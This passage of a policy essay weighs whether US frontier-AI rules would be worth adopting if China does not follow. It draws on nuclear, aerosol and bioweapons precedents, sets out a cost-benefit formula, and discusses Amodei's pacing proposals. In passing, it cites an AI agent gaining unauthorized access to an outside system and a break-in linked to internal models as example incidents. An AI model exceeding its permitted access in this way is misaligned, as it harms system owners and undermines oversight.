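| US, CFC aerosols, 1978 | Yes | Low | None | About a dozen producing countries | Partly |
| US, anti-satellite tests, 2022 | Yes | Low | Moderate | Four | Not by Russia, China or India |

Other countries followed most fully when they had their own reasons to stop. Gorbachev feared losing control of his warheads, and biologists in other countries feared the same accidents as the Americans. As in the accident game, the followers were in danger from their own technology, so it is hard to know how much credit the first mover deserves.

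Even when a country gives up little by stopping first, its rivals decide whether to follow based on what they would lose themselves. Nixon gave up weapons that his advisers considered almost useless, but Soviet generals and scientists expected to gain something from them. The United States also gave up little with its 2022 pledge, but its main rivals still refused.

Timing mattered in nearly all the nuclear cases. The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958 after a series of tests, Gorbachev's critics accused him of doing the same in 1985, and China and France finished their tests before stopping in 1996. A country that is behind, or halfway through a program, tends to finish what it considers essential before it agrees to stop.

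Whether rivals could see a country's restraint explains less than one might expect about whether they followed it. Everyone could see that Gorbachev had stopped nuclear testing, but the United States kept testing. In 1991 neither side could count the other's warheads, yet the American and Soviet leaders acted within days of each other. Visibility seems to matter more for whether restraint lasts and whether people believe in it afterward. The Soviet Union could cheat on the biological weapons ban for two decades because outsiders could not inspect its laboratories.

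When rivals partly matched a country's restraint, a binding agreement often took years to follow. It took five years from the first Soviet test halt to the 1963 test ban treaty, nine from the American aerosol ban to the Montreal Protocol, and eleven from Gorbachev's test moratorium to the 1996 test ban treaty. Other events helped each time, including the Cuban missile crisis, the ozone hole and the end of the Cold War.

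Eight cases can't prove any of this, because a pattern could easily appear by chance in so few cases with so many differences between them. Three concern nuclear tests, so they aren't independent, and most of the others involved the Soviet Union or Russia. The cases are also famous, so the list favors dramatic successes and failures over restraint that nobody noticed. Governments that expected no response often didn't hold back at all, so rivals probably matched restraint more often in these cases than they would if countries held back at random.

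### Where frontier AI fits

*Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a June 2026 paper by the historian Niall Ferguson, compares America's position in AI with its monopoly on the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949. Ferguson says the Soviet Union was not ready to discuss limits until it had caught up in the 1970s. He thinks China has a reason to talk much earlier, because it is behind and afraid of an American cyberattack. He wants the United States to restrain itself, and he wants both countries to stop models as powerful as Mythos from spreading, much as the nuclear powers tried to stop the spread of the bomb.

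China's fear could help produce a deal, but it could also make China hurry, and Ferguson himself warns that it might lead China to move against Taiwan. In his comparison, he praises Truman's restraint during the American nuclear monopoly, but the Soviet Union did not slow its bomb program in return and tested its first bomb in August 1949. China stopped its nuclear tests only after it had caught up on what it needed, which fits that history better than it fits Ferguson's hope.

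A freeze on AI would in one respect be harder to arrange than a halt to nuclear tests. When the United States stopped testing alone in 1992, it kept its warheads and everything it had learned from more than a thousand tests. An American AI developer that paused alone would also keep its models, but they could be out of date within months. The leader would therefore lose more by stopping first, and a follower would have even more reason to catch up before agreeing to stop.

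Frontier AI has high military value in both countries, so in this respect it is much closer to nuclear testing than to aerosol cans. Ferguson cites reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's Claude alongside Palantir's Maven system to analyze data during its war with Iran. He thinks such reports almost certainly exaggerate AI's importance but still frighten America's rivals.

AI is harder to classify by visibility, because satellites can find a data center but can't show what its chips are doing. An AI weapons program could hide inside an ordinary business more easily than the Soviet biological weapons program Biopreparat hid behind drug production, because the same model can write software for customers and attack code for an army. But training at the frontier needs far more equipment and electricity than a biological laboratory.

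Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, argues that the nuclear comparison supports institutions that include rivals, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, and criticizes Amodei for relying on a coalition of democracies instead. He acknowledges that biology is a less encouraging precedent, since countries spent about a decade negotiating inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention before the talks collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. He concludes that governments should start designing ways to verify AI limits early. The Soviet case supports his argument for verification, but it doesn't show that inspectors could have found such a well-hidden program.

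Ferguson counts two governments and around five leading companies, perhaps fewer. That small number is closer to the nuclear cases than to CFCs, but it may grow, since Anthropic expected other developers to match Mythos within six to 18 months. A newcomer can also upset an arrangement between the leaders, as when Khrushchev used France's nuclear tests as an excuse to resume Soviet testing in 1961.

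Which precedent applies depends on what the United States asks China to match. A short delay before releasing a model that could help someone make a disease resembles the 1974 pause, because both require little sacrifice and an accident could happen in the follower's own country. A long halt to training resembles Gorbachev's moratorium, because both involve work of high military value and a rival that wants to continue. Even the partly successful test halts and the aerosol ban took five years or more to lead to a treaty, while the American lead in AI is probably about six months.

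## Which American rules would be worth having if no one followed?

If China takes years to match an American rule, or never does, the rule has to be worth having for what it achieves on its own. In *AI Regulation and the China Question*, Sunstein (2026) argues that whether domestic regulation makes sense without an agreement with China depends on which harm the regulation prevents. He is answering people who say it makes no sense without one.

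Under the old law of nuisance, Americans can sue a power plant that pollutes the air around their homes. Nobody tells them to wait until Chinese courts offer the same remedy, because both the harm and the benefit of stopping it occur in the United States. The same is true of the Clean Air Act. People can argue about whether its benefits exceed its costs, but what China does hardly affects the answer.

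Climate rules are harder to justify if the United States acts alone, because carbon dioxide from any country warms all of them, and the United States emits only about an eighth of the total. Sunstein thinks that acting alone is probably worthwhile anyway. Rules that cut carbon dioxide also cut other pollutants that kill people nearby, and they slightly reduce the damage that warming does to Americans. He would count the benefits to foreigners too, but his argument doesn't depend on them. He concedes that a country might hold off on regulation to get a better international deal, though he thinks domestic rules are more likely to encourage other countries to act. He doesn't defend that claim at length, and the evidence from other technologies is mixed.

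Some AI rules would be worth having even if no other country adopted them. American courts can already hold AI companies liable for libel, trespass and fraud, and it would be strange to suspend those laws until China had similar ones. Sunstein imagines an AI commission that would build on existing law, as the Federal Trade Commission does, to protect property and computer systems from harm at home. He says China's inaction would be mostly irrelevant to whether that was a good idea, though a badly designed rule could backfire, for example by discouraging both AI cyberattacks and the AI that defends against them. He therefore wants the commission only if it protects against serious domestic risks, leaves useful innovation alone and doesn't endanger American interests.

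Matt Reardon, a reader who commented below the essay, accepts that some rules make sense whatever China does. But he thinks the current dispute is about rules strong enough to make people feel secure against threats to humanity's survival. Such rules would restrict work that might let one country win everything but also carries a small chance of ruin for everyone. Unlike carbon emissions, where each extra ton does a little more harm, AI may have a threshold beyond which no one can catch the leader. Reardon doesn't claim to know whether it does.

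He is right about proposals for a halt, but politicians also use the competitive argument against much milder rules, where Sunstein's reply works well.

### A test for acting alone

Both positions fit into one test. An American rule is worthwhile if

D + sB + m(1 − s)B > C

D is the purely domestic benefit, such as less fraud against Americans. B is the benefit to Americans if every country complied and reduced a shared danger, and s is the share of B that American action secures alone. The degree of matching, m, runs from 0 if rivals ignore the rule to 1 if they fully match it. C is what the United States gives up by adopting the rule, including any lost lead.

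Suppose D is 2, B is 10 and s is 0.5. Acting alone brings a benefit of 7, and full matching adds 5. A rule that costs 6 is worth having even if nobody follows. A rule that costs 8 breaks even only if m is at least 0.2. A rule that costs 13 is never worth having, because the benefit is at most 12.

These numbers are illustrative, and people disagree most about the most important terms. B depends on how likely a catastrophe is. The value of s is high if the danger comes mainly from the world's most advanced model, because American developers then cause most of it. If any careless developer can cause the disaster, s is low and American restraint does little more than delay it. The evidence suggests that m is low for burdensome limits and higher for easy precautions. The largest part of C is the value of a few months' lead, which could be modest or enormous.

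Reardon's objection amounts to a claim that B is very large and s very small. With B at 100, s at 0.05 and D still at 2, acting alone again brings 7. For a rule costing 20 to be worthwhile, m would then need to be only about 0.14, because even a little matching is valuable when so much is at stake. But anyone who thinks AI is powerful enough to make B that large will probably also value the lead highly, which raises the cost of the rule. If the rule cost 60, m would have to be about 0.56.

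The formula is too harsh on strict rules in one respect, because it treats C as fixed even though the United States loses less of its lead if China matches a rule. Suppose the rule costing 8 consists of 2 in delayed products and 6 in lost lead, and the lost lead shrinks in proportion to m. The break-even value of m then falls from 0.2 to about 0.09. The rule costing 13 could also be worthwhile if, for example, 11 of that cost were lost lead and m were above about 0.38.

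### Six rules compared

The table gives rough judgments for the main kinds of rule, assuming a lead of about six months.

| Rule | Main benefit without matching | Cost to the lead | Worth having alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Outsiders learn how American developers manage risks | Almost none | Yes |
| Incident reporting | Other developers can avoid the same accident | Almost none | Yes |
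| Liability | Companies take more care and compensate victims | Small, except perhaps for open weights | Yes, for harms a company can pay for |
| Pre-release testing | Defenders get time before a dangerous ability spreads | The length of the test, once | Probably, if the tests are good and quick |
| Licensing | An agency can stop dangerous training | No fixed limit | Only if narrow and fast |
| Long halt | A delay no longer than the lead | Very large | Probably not |

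Transparency rules would be worth having even if no one followed, mainly because they would be so easy to set up. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, went through OpenAI's June proposal for federal rules clause by clause and found transparency the easiest part to set up, since Congress could copy the forms that California and Europe already use. She worries that the benefit could also be small. A developer would write its own safety framework, report on it and decide what to black out, and the yearly audit would check only whether the company had followed that framework. She suggests that developers file a complete, confidential version with a regulator. Confidentiality would also reduce a problem from the theory of races, that a rival may take more risks if it learns it is close behind.

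Incident reports can help any developer that learns from them, including a Chinese one, so an American reporting rule would provide much of its benefit even if no other country adopted one. But it is hard to decide what developers should report. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and four years later, Khan writes, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. A federal AI law would do better to name specific events, such as an agent gaining access to an outside system without permission.

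Liability is the rule most like Sunstein's nuisance law. Weaker courts in China don't reduce what an American can recover by suing over money lost because of a defective AI agent. But liability does little about a disaster too large for the company to pay for, so it secures D much better than B.

The benefit of pre-release testing depends on how long it takes for a similar model to appear elsewhere. Suppose testers find that an American model could help a novice attack a power grid, and the developer holds it back. If a Chinese company publishes an equally capable open-weight model six months later, the test has given the grid's operators six months to repair their systems. That could easily justify a two-month wait for testing, but only if testers can recognize the danger, since otherwise the wait achieves nothing. According to Khan, evaluators lack agreed methods even for measuring hacking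 and biological abilities, and have no accepted way to measure loss of control.

OpenAI's proposal leaves release decisions to developers and lets them go ahead if the government misses a testing deadline. Khan points out that the testing requirement would then be only as effective as the agency's capacity to keep up. Still, if federal testers found a serious flaw, they could publicize it or warn the companies most exposed, and a developer that released the model anyway would be in a weak position in court.

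Licensing could prevent more harm, because it can cover internal models like those behind the Hugging Face break-in. But an agency that can refuse permission for any reason, with no deadline, could use up a six-month lead on a single decision. A license is defensible even if no other country adopts one, provided it covers only a few clearly dangerous abilities and the agency has to decide within weeks. The broader the license, the harder it is to defend unless China does something similar.

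The value of a long halt depends most on whether foreign competitors match it. Americans would give up products they want, so D may be negative. Most of C is the lost lead, which full matching would largely remove.

### Rules that need less matching

A rule that covers every company selling in the United States reduces the need for other countries to match it, though only in the American market. If an American company and a Chinese company must pass the same test before selling to an American hospital, the Chinese company gets no advantage there from looser rules at home. It keeps that advantage in other countries and in military work. The rule also needs separate duties for customers who download open-weight models.

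Other governments may also resist. In January 2012 the European Union began requiring all airlines that used its airports, wherever they were based, to hold permits for their carbon emissions. China told its airlines not to take part without its approval, and Congress passed a law that let the American government forbid its airlines to take part. That November the EU suspended the rule for flights to and from other continents. Four years later the UN's aviation agency adopted a weaker worldwide scheme. The EU's attempt may have helped bring that about, but the EU could not impose its own rule on everyone.

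Congress could also write a rule that lapses if rivals don't match it. Suppose the rule that costs 8 would last two years, with its costs and benefits spread evenly, and that China either fully matches it after six months or never does. The first six months produce a net loss of 0.25. If China then matches the rule, the remaining 18 months produce a net gain of 3; if it doesn't, keeping the rule loses another 0.75. A rule that stays in force for the full two years regardless needs about a 27% chance of matching to be worthwhile, while one that lapses after six months without a match needs only about 8%.

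The 1992 nuclear testing law allowed American tests to resume if another country tested after the deadline. The EU took the reverse approach with its climate target. In 2007 it promised to cut emissions by 20% from their 1990 level by 2020 whatever others did, and by 30% if other developed countries made comparable commitments. The offer evidently didn't persuade enough other countries, and the EU never moved to 30%, but it kept the 20% target, which it considered worthwhile alone. American AI law could combine the two approaches, with reporting and testing duties that always apply and stricter limits on training that take effect only if China adopts similar ones.

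It is hard to decide when a rival has matched a rule. American companies that dislike a limit would have a reason to report Chinese cheating, and the government might have no way to check. Congress could instead tie the rule to something easier to measure, such as the American lead in AI, and relax it whenever the lead fell below three months. But estimates of the lead vary widely with the method, so the law would have to specify a method in advance, and Chinese developers could make the lead look larger by hiding their best models.

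### Amodei's three steps

The best-known plan for reducing dependence on China comes from Amodei, whose September essay has three steps. In the first, each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so they can check its safety practices and report incidents. In the second, developers and governments in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and limits to the pace of AI progress. The third is coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as verification allows. Amodei says the steps need not happen strictly in order, and that pacing doesn't mean stopping training.

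Embedding evaluators in AI companies requires no Chinese cooperation, and Anthropic committed to it without waiting for its competitors. *AI: Between Two Monsters* (Douglas, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis soon agreed to do the same. American companies thus matched one another quickly, though the measure places little burden on them. Embedded evaluators also make any later agreement easier to check, because someone outside the company can see whether it keeps its promises.

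Coordination among democracies is more demanding. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier itself. In *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, Parekh (2026) explains that the government could block an internal training run as well as a release, which comes close to requiring a license to train. Amodei wants a defined process for such decisions, and his company has particular reason to want one after the June export order.

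In September, Amodei considered two ways to control the pace of frontier AI development. One was to cap the computing power that developers use for research on new capabilities. The other was to hold back a model that reaches a dangerous level of ability without matching safeguards. He now prefers the second, which rewards developers for making their models safer, whereas a cap would slow everyone equally. But a cap might be easier to verify in an agreement with China, since inspectors could count chips without examining either country's best models.

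The speed limit would require a developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Parekh reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Suppose a developer finishes a model every four months, and each would speed up its research by 10% compared with the one before. Its staff can keep using the old model while they wait, so a 90-day wait loses about nine days of progress per model, or 27 days a year. If each new model sped up research by 30%, the developer would lose 81 days a year, and a six-month lead would be gone in a little over two years if China didn't slow down. The speed limit therefore slows a developer only slightly while AI contributes little to research. It slows progress most when AI is improving itself fastest, which is also when people most need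 time to check the results.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published an essay hours after Amodei's. They called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, but Parekh notes that they named no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. Their plan depends on companies matching each other voluntarily, while Amodei's would bind American companies by law. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which improves the prospects for such a law, though Trump could veto it.

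The third step is the least certain. In September Amodei said that any international agreement would have to be highly verifiable, or so narrow that cheating wouldn't be catastrophic. In a December 6 post, he wrote that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should stop alone, but that they should join "a truly global, verifiable pause that included China", as quoted in International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026). He thought the chances of getting such a pause were "very low", and the chances of keeping it in place for long even lower, "but we should try".

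Less than a week earlier he had called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The two statements are partly consistent. He rejected a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and that reason would no longer apply if China paused too. But he also cited AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely, which are reasons against a global pause as well.

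Amodei considers a general slowdown more realistic. Democracies would regulate their own developers and slow China through export controls, better security and action against distillation. China would also restrain its developers somewhat, because AI threatens the Communist Party's control, and the two sides would negotiate a few limits, such as a ban on the most horrific military uses. In the test's terms, most of this plan lowers C. China isn't matching American rules when it adopts limits for its own reasons, so the United States can't count those limits as a benefit of its rules, but they do protect the American lead.

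Reports of the December post differ on how much time this would gain. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) says Amodei expected a global pause to give safety research at least an extra year or two. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) says the broader combination of measures would gain one or two years in an optimistic case. If the combination could gain that much time, there would be less need to rely entirely on an agreement that might not last.

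### Would these rules favor incumbents or China?

Amodei's company, Anthropic, would help set the pace of a race it is winning. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but thinks people should stop entrusting Amodei with so much power. This is a good objection to agreements among companies, but a weaker one to a law, since Congress can reject Anthropic's draft and give the decisions to an agency.

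Even a fair-minded agency could accidentally favor large companies, because a fixed cost hurts a small company more. Compliance at the earlier guess of $100 million a year would be trivial for Anthropic but would have taken nearly all of Z.ai's 2025 revenue. Khan compares audits and testing to a "tollbooth" at the point where a start-up reaches the frontier. New York's exemption for smaller companies avoids some of this burden, but it would also exempt an American company of Z.ai's size whose model is very good at hacking. Congress could cover every developer of a dangerous model and pay for the small developers' tests.

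Douglas makes the more common complaint that the United States would have to hold back before it knew whether China would. He quotes Mark Zuckerberg, who wrote in August that a policy slowing American releases "even by a month" could add significant risk to American leadership. A month is a sixth of a six-month lead, so the concern is reasonable for a rule that delays every model by a month. It is much less persuasive for a rule that causes a single one-month delay. It doesn't apply to incident reports, and embedded evaluators don't require anyone to wait for China either.

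Ryan, who objects to relying on democracies alone, proposes a United Nations process on verification and an international body with authority to restrict the most dangerous systems. These could eventually make foreign competitors more likely to match American rules, but for years the rules would have to be worth having without either one.

Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that one way to win is to supply the open-weight model everyone else builds on, and that China is already ahead, with three billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models in six months. Amodei wants developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, which nobody can do once its weights are public. American rules didn't create China's lead, but the plan could make it permanent. The best American open-weight model is about six months behind the closed ones, so a fixed capability limit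 that covered today's best closed models would also cover it around the middle of 2027.

Once a Chinese model with the same dangerous ability is free to download, blocking the release of an American one protects almost nobody. Congress could let the limit on American open-weight models rise whenever that happens, so that their developers wouldn't stay behind for no benefit. But the least careful developer in the world would then determine what Americans may publish. That is a good reason to keep seeking a Chinese limit on open weights, even if the other American rules are worth having without a Chinese equivalent.
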